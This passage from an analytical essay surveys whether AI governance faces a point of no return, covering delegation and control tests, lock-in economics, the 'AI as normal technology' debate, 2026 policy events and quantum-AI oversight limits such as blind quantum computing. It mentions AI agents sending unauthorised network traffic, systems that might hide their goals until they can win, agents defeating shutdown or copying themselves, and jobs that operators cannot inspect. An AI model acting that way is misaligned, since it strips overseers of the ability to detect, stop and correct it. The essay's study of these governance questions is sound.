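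The path is gradual but ends in an obvious collapse. The last good chance to prevent it would come earlier, and might not be visible at the time. Suppose a shock of size 2 arrives about once a year, one of size 5 once a decade and one of size 10 once a century. A society that can absorb anything smaller than 10 can expect to last about a hundred years. If accumulated damage lowers its tolerance to 5, it can expect to last about ten years, and at 2, about one. This example has no threshold, and repairing the damage helps at any stage before the fatal shock.

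Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that shocks spread, but it is weaker evidence that recovery would be impossible, since most of those economies recovered. Her distinction between decisive and accumulative catastrophes matters for governance because central control of advanced AI development might prevent a decisive catastrophe, while an accumulative one calls for many regulators who watch their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do with systemic risk.

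### Giving control away

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations lose control through small decisions, giving it away "one delegation at a time" until nobody is in a position to refuse. Under its test, an organisation has control only if somebody can detect that something is seriously wrong, challenge the decision behind it, stop the system and reverse what it did. That person must also have something to lose by failing to act.

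The test is demanding because control requires all four abilities together. If each works 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four work together 81% of the time. If each falls to 80%, all four work together only 41% of the time, even though no single decline looks like giving up control. Outside evaluators at AI companies can often detect and challenge, but Rosenbacke and colleagues know of no company that has said who outside it could stop anything. Detection can also come late. Some OpenAI engineers saw unauthorised network traffic from AI agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July.

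AI agents make delegation easy to forget. An agent stores an instruction but not the reason for it, and keeps carrying it out after the person who gave it has changed jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this with a power of attorney, a written document that gives a named person limited control and that the giver can withdraw. They propose that every agent have a named owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

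They also collected fifty older mechanisms for keeping power in check, from the football referee to a Talmudic rule that a unanimous guilty verdict acquits the accused. They coded each by the question it helps to answer:

| What the mechanism mainly addresses | Number |
|---|---|
| Who inside an organisation can say no | 14 |
| Who outside it checks the decision | 13 |
| Whether checking keeps up with action | 10 |
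| All three questions | 8 |
| Why the answers should be public | 5 |

Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that almost every mechanism began as one rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest. If so, organisations could also take control back one step at a time. But the coding does not cover how each mechanism began, and a list of well-known mechanisms that survived leaves out the single rules that led nowhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the examples illustrative and say they are not evidence that the mechanisms would work for AI. Three of the four authors also disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, and their proposals would presumably help to sell such tools. The list shows that societies have often built ways to say no, but not how often they rebuilt one after giving it away.

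*AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) gives a more mathematical account of delegation. In its model, organisations send work to whichever person or system does it best for the cost, and each task that AI takes over makes neighbouring processes better suited to AI. As AI makes more decisions, small risks add up. If each decision has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one is about 10% after 100,000 decisions and 63% after a million.

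Shu and Wei prove that people stay in control if AI never has authority over irreversible decisions, never directly controls critical resources, and cannot expand its own powers without outside approval. The result is nearly true by definition. The hard part is keeping those limits in place, and Shu and Wei expect competition to erode them.

### The arithmetic of entrenchment

If people gave control away in small steps, it isn't obvious why they couldn't take it back the same way. The economist W. Brian Arthur offered an explanation in a 1989 paper on how technologies become entrenched, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. He modelled users who choose between two technologies, each of which improves as more people adopt it. The economic historian Douglas Puffert gives a numerical example in *Path Dependence*. Half the users value option A at 10 and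 option B at 8, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each option gains 0.1 in value for every existing user. Users arrive one at a time in random order, choose whichever option is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it.

To apply this to AI, let A mean leaving some type of decision to human staff and B mean handing it to AI. B improves with use because suppliers, training courses and regulations adapt to it. At first the lead changes at random. If B is ahead by 10 users, A still has about a one-in-four chance of winning. Once B leads by more than 20, its extra users outweigh the natural advantage of 2 that A has for those who prefer it. From then on everyone chooses B, and its lead only grows. On average, one option gains a lead this large after about 440 users, and which one does depends on who happened to arrive early.

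A government can still intervene by paying people to choose A. The subsidy that makes the next A-preferring user indifferent is

subsidy = 0.1 × (B's lead) − 2.

The subsidy needed for the next user is 3 at a lead of 50 and 18 at a lead of 200. The government must also keep paying until the lead is back down to 20, after which A wins without help. If all new users are of the A-preferring type, this means paying 30 users a total of 46.5 from a lead of 50, and 180 users a total of 1,629 from a lead of 200. A lead four times as large therefore costs 35 times as much to reverse. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents an earlier version of the model and draws the same policy lesson, that small subsidies achieve nothing while large ones swing the whole market.

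In the model, the market stops correcting itself once the lead passes a threshold of just over 20, but reversal never becomes impossible. A government that can afford at most 3 per user has until the lead reaches 50 to act, and one that can afford 18 has until it reaches 200. The deadline depends on the means available, as with the falling ball and the net.

The numbers also depend on B improving by 0.1 per user forever. If the improvement stopped at 100 users and nobody used A, the subsidy would never exceed 8. Governments can also do more than pay people one by one. Arthur's introductory example is an island where drivers must settle on one side of the road. Once they have, paying individual drivers to change sides would be useless and dangerous. Yet Sweden moved all its traffic from left to right overnight in 1967, because the state could change the rule for everyone at once. Gradual loss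 of control is most worrying if it also weakens the state's ability to do this, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Does harmful lock-in happen?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck this way. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), they accept that history can affect which technology wins, and that people sometimes regret choices whose drawbacks they couldn't have foreseen. They dispute the stronger claim that people stay with an option they know is worse when replacing it would be worth the cost. If a better option exists, somebody can usually profit by getting people to switch, for example by selling it below cost at first.

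Their best-known criticism is of the economic historian Paul David's account of the QWERTY keyboard. David had argued that QWERTY won because typing schools taught it first, and that it kept better layouts out of the market. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak layout were dubious, that its advantage was at most 2–6%, and that retraining typists would not pay. The usability expert Donald Norman puts Dvorak's advantage at about 10%. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) concluded that claims of lock-in to inferior outcomes had no empirical support in private markets. They added that "in nonmarket contexts less is known", an important exception here because much of governance takes place outside markets.

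David, in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, replied that path dependence doesn't require a market failure, so disproving a market failure doesn't disprove path dependence. Puffert describes a case that is harder for the critics to explain. British railways used small coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, although the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915. By one estimate, modern wagons and equipment under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and others owned many of the wagons, regulations forced the railways to carry them or pay compensation, and no railway would save much until most of the old wagons had gone. The wagons were replaced only after the state nationalised both the coal industry and the railways. Puffert isn't sure that this case meets the critics' strictest test, because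 nobody has worked out whether changing the institutions earlier would have been worth the cost.

The example of the wagons supports both sides of the argument about AI. Informed people could see the waste for decades but could not end it, because the rules protected those who benefited. The state ended it once it changed the ownership.

With AI, however, the concern is control rather than efficiency. An economy could become more efficient while most people lost their say in it, and it would still pass Liebowitz and Margolis's test. Their point about foresight applies better to AI. Typewriter buyers in the 1880s had no warning that they were choosing a standard for the next century. Governments have been warned about AI, which makes an accidental lock-in less likely than it was with keyboards. But the warning doesn't help much if every government sees the problem and waits for the others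 to act.

### How dependent people are in 2026

The easiest figures to collect measure use rather than dependence. A count of users includes people who would hardly notice if the service closed. The share of a company's code that AI writes is more informative but still ambiguous. If AI writes 80% of the code at a company whose engineers could write it themselves at twice the cost, giving up AI would be expensive but possible. Another company with the same share may be unable to function without AI because its engineers have left or no longer understand the code.

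Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors will not let AI companies slow down. They cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic entered agreements for computing capacity worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Much of that sum is committed over several years. The figure shows that suppliers and investors would have a strong reason to oppose a slowdown, but not that a government couldn't overrule them. Even if the whole sum were lost, it would come to less than 2% of one year's American GDP, though Anthropic is only one company.

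In a 2026 survey for a company that sells control tools, 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved AI agents in their systems, and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the numbers are rough. Organisations may often delegate without noticing, which would fit the gradual view. But these organisations did find the agents, and nothing in the figures suggests they couldn't switch them off.

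Kulveit and colleagues propose better indicators, including the share of GDP that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the amount that AI systems spend without supervision. A lasting fall in labour's 60% share of GDP would suggest that their mechanism was at work, though it could have other causes. The most direct test would be to stop using AI for a while. A hospital could run for a day without it and record what failed, who knew how to do the work by hand, and what the day cost. Repeating this every year would show whether going back was becoming more expensive, and how quickly.

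## The view that no such point has been shown

Some researchers think neither the sudden nor the gradual account gives good reason to expect AI to become ungovernable, though they don't claim to have proved that it can't. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), by two computer scientists at Princeton, makes the fullest case. It calls AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it can transform society but people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

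Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 20% could agree with them about the median and still want to spend a lot on preventing one. Their forecast alone therefore doesn't settle how much precaution is sensible, which depends on their reasons for thinking that control will last.

### Capability and power

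Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. A model may be able to design a drug, but it needs a laboratory, money and a regulator's approval before patients can take the drug. Companies have to turn the model into a product, users have to learn to work with it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, so governments have many places to intervene. Most of the limits on a system's power lie outside it, and it can't remove them by improving its own design.

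How much time this gives a government depends on how fast AI spreads. Suppose a law takes three years and a government starts work on it when 5% of companies use a risky product. If the product takes 20 years to get from 5% to 95% of companies, along the usual S-shaped curve, about 11% will use it when the law takes effect. If the product spreads that far in three years, 95% will.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades. They report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to about 12% in 2024. These figures are old, and *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users, though user counts are a weak measure of both adoption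 and dependence. Use of the reasoning models also jumped once GPT-5 began choosing a model automatically, which complicates their forecast because it suggests that a company can sometimes remove a barrier to adoption overnight.

The distinction between capability and power also holds only if a system has no access beyond what people give it. MIRI expects a superintelligence to get access by hacking or persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that alignment is only one way to control it. They say operators can also restrict each system to the access its task requires, monitor it, install mechanisms that halt it when something goes wrong, and leave important decisions to people, and that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". That looks too confident after the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's delay in understanding its own agents' network traffic. Better monitoring might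 have helped, but a leading AI company didn't have it.

### Resilience

Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals, who don't need to reorganise a hospital to attack it. The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of the economic argument but not the argument about safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argues that AI is abnormal because it develops dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this can justify keeping products off the market.

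*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) replies that governments should invest in *resilience*, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. For cyberattacks, this means helping schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix weaknesses. For biological attacks, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work no matter who built the AI, and some of them help even if the attacker doesn't use AI.

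The alternative is nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Kapoor and Narayanan think it would gain a few months at most, because rivals soon match the leading models, and that governments would have to keep extending their powers to maintain it. They also consider it brittle. One barrier that stops 95% of attacks is about as good as five independent barriers that each stop half, which together stop 97%. But a technical breakthrough that defeats the single barrier leaves no protection, while one that defeats one of the five leaves four that still stop 94%. The five barriers would have less of an advantage if the same AI could get past all of them, since they would no longer be independent.

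Resilience also requires a lot of work by many people, because the tools for defence exist but don't help until somebody installs the repairs. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with AI, important but insufficient. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) cites a review that found 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded fix.

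Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is bad at resilience policy. Resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, whereas the president can issue an emergency order alone. This is probably the weakest part of their case, because their preferred approach depends on a competence they say the government lacks. They answer that governments need the same competence for every other technology and should therefore acquire it.

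### Where they stand after 2026

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor barely discussed recursive self-improvement. They thought that it was far off and that it wouldn't produce superintelligence anyway, because the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the technology. They conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI did begin to improve itself. Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, responded in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputed six of their theses, including that adoption will be slow and that control is sufficient without alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that Alexander had misjudged where the two sides disagree, since self-improvement was central to his view but not to theirs.

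Self-improvement has since become more important to this view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example from self-improvement. In a note that September, he argued that people keep control as long as they remain involved at enough stages of AI research, even if AI does every task that anyone can specify. Full self-improvement, with AI building its successors in a closed loop, could end that. He thinks regulating this loop would be better than limiting computing power, and he welcomed OpenAI's statement that fully autonomous self-improvement could cause people to lose practical control over AI development.

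This is a considerable concession, because if closing the loop could end human control, there is a last moment to prevent a company from closing it. Unlike MIRI, Narayanan still thinks that this moment isn't near and that self-improvement might not lead to superintelligence. But they now disagree partly about how likely a known danger is and when it might arrive. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned the same month that automating AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", and urged governments to act.

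Two months later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improvement. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, but think that human and organisational change will set the pace of social transformation. They distinguish open-ended research from tasks with easily checked answers, on which AI has improved rapidly. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers AI agents had written.

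The distinction helps explain AI's recent success in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, but it may not hold for long. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. A fixed coding agent ran the experiments, so the test covered only part of a researcher's job, though that part requires judgement.

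### Who benefits from talk of last chances

O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the systems they warn about. By presenting superintelligence as inevitable and dangerous, they make themselves its indispensable guardians, a role that suits them because it calls for enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a few people. O'Sullivan adds that governments, meanwhile, neglect existing harms, such as software that dictates a warehouse worker's every movement. One example is a 2023 American executive order that placed its strictest duties on very large models, many of them not yet built.

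Others criticise the language. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) traces the debate to 1990s science fiction, particularly Vernor Vinge's idea of a "Singularity" at which AI rapidly outgrows its makers. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that such metaphors misdirect public concern and the law. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. People can evidently use the idea of a decisive threshold to argue for a race as well as for a halt.

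The warnings may still be true, but a company's incentive to issue them affects how much weight they deserve. Suppose a reader thinks a danger has a 10% chance of being real. If a company would issue a warning with 80% probability when the danger is real and 60% when it isn't, because warnings attract investors either way, its warning should raise the reader's estimate only to about 13%. If someone with nothing to gain would issue one with 80% probability when the danger is real and 10% when it isn't, their warning should raise the estimate to about 47%.

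O'Sullivan's explanation fits executives who want light regulation, but not MIRI, which wants a worldwide halt, or Aguirre, who wants criminal liability for executives. It also conflates inevitability with a last chance. If superintelligence is inevitable, no policy can prevent it, but if there is a last chance, some policy still can. The view that nothing is urgent serves commercial interests too, because it benefits companies that want to sell AI without new rules.

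### Revising rules as effects appear

If nobody can foresee a technology's effects, governments can pass provisional rules, watch what happens and revise them. This approach, called *adaptive regulation*, would resolve much of the Collingridge dilemma. To support the general approach, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo, who is on the other side of the debate. He predicted the technical progress of the following years remarkably well but, as he later conceded, was mostly wrong about its social effects. A government that had planned around his social predictions would have prepared for the wrong problems.

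Adaptive regulation works only if revision keeps up with the harm. A regulator that reviews its rules every two years and needs another year to amend them may leave a new problem uncorrected for three years. In that time, harm that doubles every year grows eightfold, and harm that doubles every four months grows 512-fold. Automatic triggers, such as a duty to suspend a product after a certain number of incidents, would shorten the delay.

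Some measures have to be in place before they are needed. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises a proposal by RAND, an American research organisation, that the United States should spend money now to keep its options open. It would develop ways to verify international agreements, locate computing power, and write emergency plans. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, RAND takes superintelligence seriously, but it shares their preference for preparing for several futures rather than planning for only one. MIRI's off switch would also keep options open.

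The argument against early rules in *AI as Normal Technology* applies only to laws based on speculative dangers, as a review in Jotwell, a journal that discusses legal scholarship, points out. It doesn't count against laws on deepfakes, job losses or other harms from the AI that people already use.

### What governments did in 2026

If AI companies had already escaped government control, the United States could not have put so much pressure on Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm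 Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that a court in California had struck down a parallel designation in August as unconstitutional retaliation.

The government therefore has power over AI companies, and courts can restrain it, but the government used that power to resist limits on AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the designation as a worrying example of state control over AI. The designation supports their fear that powers created for safety could serve other purposes.

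The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents that reportedly covered safety incidents and safeguards (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could force changes to the design of its models, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The FTC needed no new law to open the inquiry. The inquiry has not yet produced a rule, and nobody knows whether it will.

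International action was slower. In November, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons after 13 years of discussion. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The agreement to start drafting is evidence against the idea that the chance to act has gone. At this speed, however, weapons will be at least two years more advanced by the time any rules apply.

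President Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, November 2026). This shows a lack of will to regulate. A government that can punish one of the leading AI companies for asking for restrictions could presumably punish it for ignoring them. The lack of will also doesn't look permanent, which Alfour's soft point of no return would require it to be. Earlier that month, Trump had said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the country far behind China, according to *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (Reuters, November 2026).

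These events are good evidence that the hard point of no return has not passed, at least for the American government and American companies. Few people who expect such a point say that it has passed. In every case the target was a company or another government, which can be fined, sued or persuaded. None of these events tested whether a government could stop a capable AI system that resisted, or recall a model that thousands of people had copied.

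### Surviving the first failure

People who expect a threshold answer all arguments from adaptation by distinguishing failures that societies can recover from and failures they can't. Societies learned to make boilers and aircraft safe by investigating explosions and crashes, which was possible because each accident left most people alive. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence removes everyone's ability to respond, nobody can revise the rules afterward. Christiano told Patel that it would be hard for humanity to recover, and that no single current method gives better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, adds that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, its later effects could still differ in kind from those of earlier technologies.

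On this view, the first failure need not be the worst. Weaker systems fail before stronger ones exist, and people usually give a system more power only after it has worked with less. Suppose society can survive a failure up to 1,000 times as damaging as the first. If each failure is twice as damaging as the one before, society survives ten and can learn from each. If each is 100 times as damaging as the one before, it survives two. Greater resilience raises the limit of 1,000, and cautious deployment limits how much worse each failure is than the last.

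The Hugging Face attack fits this answer because it was serious but survivable, and within months leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown. The answer fails if a system hides its goals until it can win, because there would be no small failures to serve as warnings. Narayanan and Kapoor need either evidence that systems won't do this or controls that would work on one that did.

### What would count against this view

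Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising, so a more capable model does not by itself refute their view. By the same reasoning, they told readers disappointed by GPT-5 that a weak release was no reason to agree with them. Evidence against their view has to concern what AI does outside the laboratory or whether laboratory work still requires people.

Narayanan's argument relies on humans staying involved in AI development. That would no longer hold if an AI company designed, trained and tested a new model without any human decisions. If AI progress then accelerated sharply, and medicine or manufacturing with it, the external obstacles would be weaker than he thinks. His claim that adoption is slow would be weaker if hospitals and banks let AI make high-stakes decisions on its own within a year or two of its release. The case for resilience would be weaker if attacks using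 AI did more damage every year in countries that had invested heavily in defence.

An AI system defeating a shutdown order would be the most direct refutation of this view, but it might come too late to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor have made two predictions that researchers can check sooner. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI were clearly better at persuasion, controls that depend on people refusing a system's requests would be much less reliable.

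## The view that quantum technology brings a threshold of its own

Mauritz Kop, a legal scholar who founded the Stanford Center for Responsible Quantum Technology, thinks quantum technology brings its own point of no return, especially when combined with AI. He makes the case in *Quantum Event Horizon*, a June 2025 essay on Futurium, a European Commission website. Systems that combine the two, known as *quantum-AI*, hardly exist yet, so most of his argument is about hypothetical machines.

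Earlier, in *How to prevent quantum-A.I. hybrids from taking over the world*, Kop and Wadhwa (2023) called for setting ethical standards while quantum technology was still young, and said that society had missed this chance with AI and nanotechnology. Despite the title, they did not explain how the hybrids might take over, and they set no deadline.

### Kop's argument

An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole. Nothing that crosses it can return, and nobody outside can see past it. Kop uses the image both for a moment after which people can no longer foresee what quantum technology will do and for a moment after which they can no longer steer it.

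The argument begins with unpredictability, which makes the Collingridge dilemma worse. A sudden breakthrough, a "ChatGPT moment" for quantum, could leave governments little time to respond. Early choices also become hard to undo. According to Kop's website, Innovation, Quantum-AI Technology & Law, decisions on standards, export controls, supply chains and research security will bind allied countries for a long time. Whoever makes the decisive breakthrough in quantum-AI might then dominate permanently and set the rules for everyone else. Quantum-AI agents would also be so fast and opaque that people could no longer oversee them.

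Kop expects AI agents to become quantum-AI agents within three to five years, between mid-2028 and mid-2030. They would be able to break today's encryption and make financial forecasts with quantum simulations. The essay gives no calculation behind these dates, and it is unclear what would count as a quantum-AI agent. A developer could already connect an ordinary AI agent to a quantum computer over the internet. That agent couldn't break today's encryption, because no quantum computer can do so yet, as The National Law Review's *Quantum Computing Is Here* (2026) notes. An agent that did its own reasoning on qubits would be much stranger, and much of Kop's argument about opacity applies only to that kind of agent.

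Governments can also lose the ability to predict events without losing the ability to control them. In early 2020 they could not predict the course of the pandemic, but they could close schools. In *A Strategic Framework for the European Quantum Act* (2025), Kop and Forrest define the horizon more carefully, as a "governance tipping point beyond which intervention becomes exponentially more difficult". But exponential growth has no tipping point. If the cost of replacing a technical standard doubles every two years, a government willing to pay eight times today's cost has six years to act, and one willing to pay 64 times has twelve. On this definition, Kop's view is a version of the gradual view in which the difficulty rises steeply.

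### What an inspector could see

Kop argues that quantum physics makes an agent harder to monitor, because observing a quantum system changes it. This is true of a running computation. A complete description of 300 qubits can take 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Measuring the qubits yields 300 bits and destroys the rest of the state, so an inspector who measures them halfway through ruins the computation and learns little.

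Ordinary electronics control every quantum computer, and the program is a list of operations that an inspector can read, store and run again. The inspector can repeat the first half of the program as often as necessary and measure the qubits each time. Estimating the probability of one outcome to within a percentage point takes about 10,000 runs. Reconstructing the whole state would take far too many, so the inspector has to decide what to look for. Repetition fails if the computation began with an unknown quantum state from outside, for example from a quantum sensor, because nobody can prepare that state again.

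An inspector may also doubt that the machine ran the stated program. In *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (2018), the computer scientist Urmila Mahadev showed how to check this using only an ordinary computer. The checker sends the quantum computer a function in which two different inputs lead to each output. The quantum computer can hold a combination of both inputs, which commits it to a particular state, but only the checker, using a secret key, can work out what the two inputs are. The checker then randomly chooses whether to test the commitment or ask for a result, and a machine that cheats will sometimes fail. If a cheating machine has a 75% chance of passing each round, it has only a 0.3% chance of passing 20 independent rounds. The protocol assumes that a certain mathematical problem is hard even for quantum computers. It also requires a much more capable machine than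 the original computation would.

Mahadev's protocol shows that a result is correct, but a correct result can still be dangerous. Judging a program requires understanding what it is for. Adding a quantum computer to an AI system makes some of its numbers unreadable, but understanding a system's purpose is already the main difficulty with ordinary AI, even though researchers can read every number in it.

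Kop's point about speed also applies to AI without quantum technology. Kop writes that no human can meaningfully oversee trillions of operations per second. A single modern AI chip performs hundreds of trillions per second, far more than a quantum computer does.

The most extreme possibility in the essay is a "hive mind" of agents linked by *entanglement*, a connection between particles that makes their measurement results correlated. Kop suggests that this could let the agents communicate regardless of distance. But entanglement cannot be used to send messages, because neither side can choose the result of its measurement. The agents would still need cables or radio, which people can monitor or cut off.

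### Jobs the operator cannot read

Blind quantum computing gives a better reason to worry about oversight. In *Universal Blind Quantum Computation* (2009), Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi showed how a customer can use someone else's quantum computer without revealing the program, the data or the result.

The customer sends the operator single qubits, each rotated by a secret angle that is a random multiple of 45°. The operator entangles them in a standard pattern and measures each one at an angle the customer specifies. If the customer needs a measurement at 90° and the secret angle is 135°, the customer asks for 225°. The operator learns nothing from this number, because all eight secret angles were equally likely. The customer also reverses the meaning of randomly chosen results, so the operator cannot interpret them either. The operator learns only the maximum size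 of the job. Physicists at Oxford ran a small version in 2024 with a trapped ion and single photons.

Most customers will probably rent quantum computers rather than own them, so a government might ask the companies that operate the machines to watch for dangerous jobs. But an operator who can't read a job can't distinguish drug research from code-breaking. Techniques for computing on encrypted data can also hide jobs from the owners of ordinary computers, though they make the work far slower.

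A government could require operators to refuse blind jobs. Operators could still check who their customers are. According to PostQuantum, a commentator's website, the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to pass a bill that would extend export controls to cloud access to quantum computers. A ban on blind jobs would be less effective if a country with a powerful machine accepted them. PostQuantum also reports that a Chinese quantum cloud service has drawn over 37 million visits from more than 60 countries, so customers already have an alternative, at least for small jobs.

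### Copies and off switches

Quantum states should be easier to control than ordinary AI in one respect, because no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose a machine could. It would turn 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. Quantum operations act separately on each part of a combination, so given an equal combination of 0 and 1, the machine would produce an equal combination of 00 and 11. That is an entangled pair, whereas two real copies would be an equal combination of 00, 01, 10 and 11.

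Stolen model weights can be copied any number of times, but an unknown quantum state can't be copied, so a thief would have to take the original and keep it from decaying. This protection is limited because a trained quantum model usually consists of the settings of a circuit, which are ordinary numbers that anyone can copy. To use them, the thief would need a suitable quantum computer, and few of those exist. For now, this shortage does more to contain quantum AI than the impossibility of copying states.

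The quantum processor should be the easiest part of a rogue AI agent to disable. Kop proposes research into "control via decoherence", a kill switch that would force the processor into a simpler classical state. *Decoherence* is the loss of a quantum state through contact with its surroundings. Engineers spend much of their effort trying to prevent it, and if they stop, the computation is lost. People would still have to deal with the agent's ordinary software, which may have copied itself elsewhere.

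### How much faster quantum-AI would be

Kop describes agents "exponentially more intelligent than a human". Quantum computers have an enormous advantage over ordinary ones at certain tasks. These include factoring large numbers, which threatens encryption, and probably simulating some molecules and materials. For many other tasks, the known advantage is modest.

Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, finds an item among *N* possibilities in roughly √*N* steps instead of *N*, which cuts a trillion steps to about a million. For a search with no structure to exploit, no quantum algorithm can do substantially better. But quantum steps are slow, largely because of the work needed to correct errors. If each takes a million times as long as an ordinary step, the gain in this example disappears. The table is based on an ordinary step taking a billionth of a second and a quantum step taking a thousandth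 of a second.

| Possibilities to search | One ordinary processor | One quantum computer | 1,000 ordinary processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 17 minutes | 17 minutes | 1 second |
| 10¹⁵ | 12 days | 9 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10¹⁸ | 32 years | 12 days | 12 days |
| 10²¹ | 32,000 years | 1 year | 32 years |

The quantum computer is faster than a thousand ordinary processors only on searches that would take those processors more than 12 days. AI companies have far more than a thousand processors. Adding quantum computers helps less than adding ordinary processors, because a thousand quantum computers would speed up the search by a factor of only about 32.

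Getting data into a quantum computer is a further problem for machine learning. In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) concluded that quantum computers will suit problems with a lot of computation and little data. Training a language model takes vast amounts of data. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) tested 12 popular quantum models on 160 datasets and found that standard classical models generally did better. The quantum models often performed as well or better with entanglement removed, which suggests that quantum effects weren't helping much.

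Research from 2025 is more mixed. *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* (Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues, 2025) argued that the features that make many quantum models trainable also let ordinary computers simulate them, sometimes after initial measurements on a quantum device. But *Generative quantum advantage for classical and quantum problems* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2025) introduced quantum models that can be trained efficiently but that ordinary computers cannot efficiently simulate, and demonstrated them on a 68-qubit processor. This is an advance, but the tasks involved specially constructed probability distributions and physical simulation. None of this work shows that a quantum computer would make a language model better at planning or persuasion. In November 2026, *Tech-Souveränität* (Kettemann, Gasser and colleagues, 2026), a German collection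 of expert comments, still described the uses of quantum computers as mainly hypothetical.

### Export controls and lasting dominance

Kop's argument about lock-in doesn't depend on how clever the agents are. Governments are already making the early choices he worries about, and export controls are the clearest example.

Countries used to coordinate such controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, but Russia has obstructed updates since 2022. According to The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the think tank IISS, the United States, the EU, the UK, Japan and others have since developed largely harmonised but legally separate systems. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that countries still discussed the quantum controls within the Wassenaar Arrangement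 before adopting them on their own.

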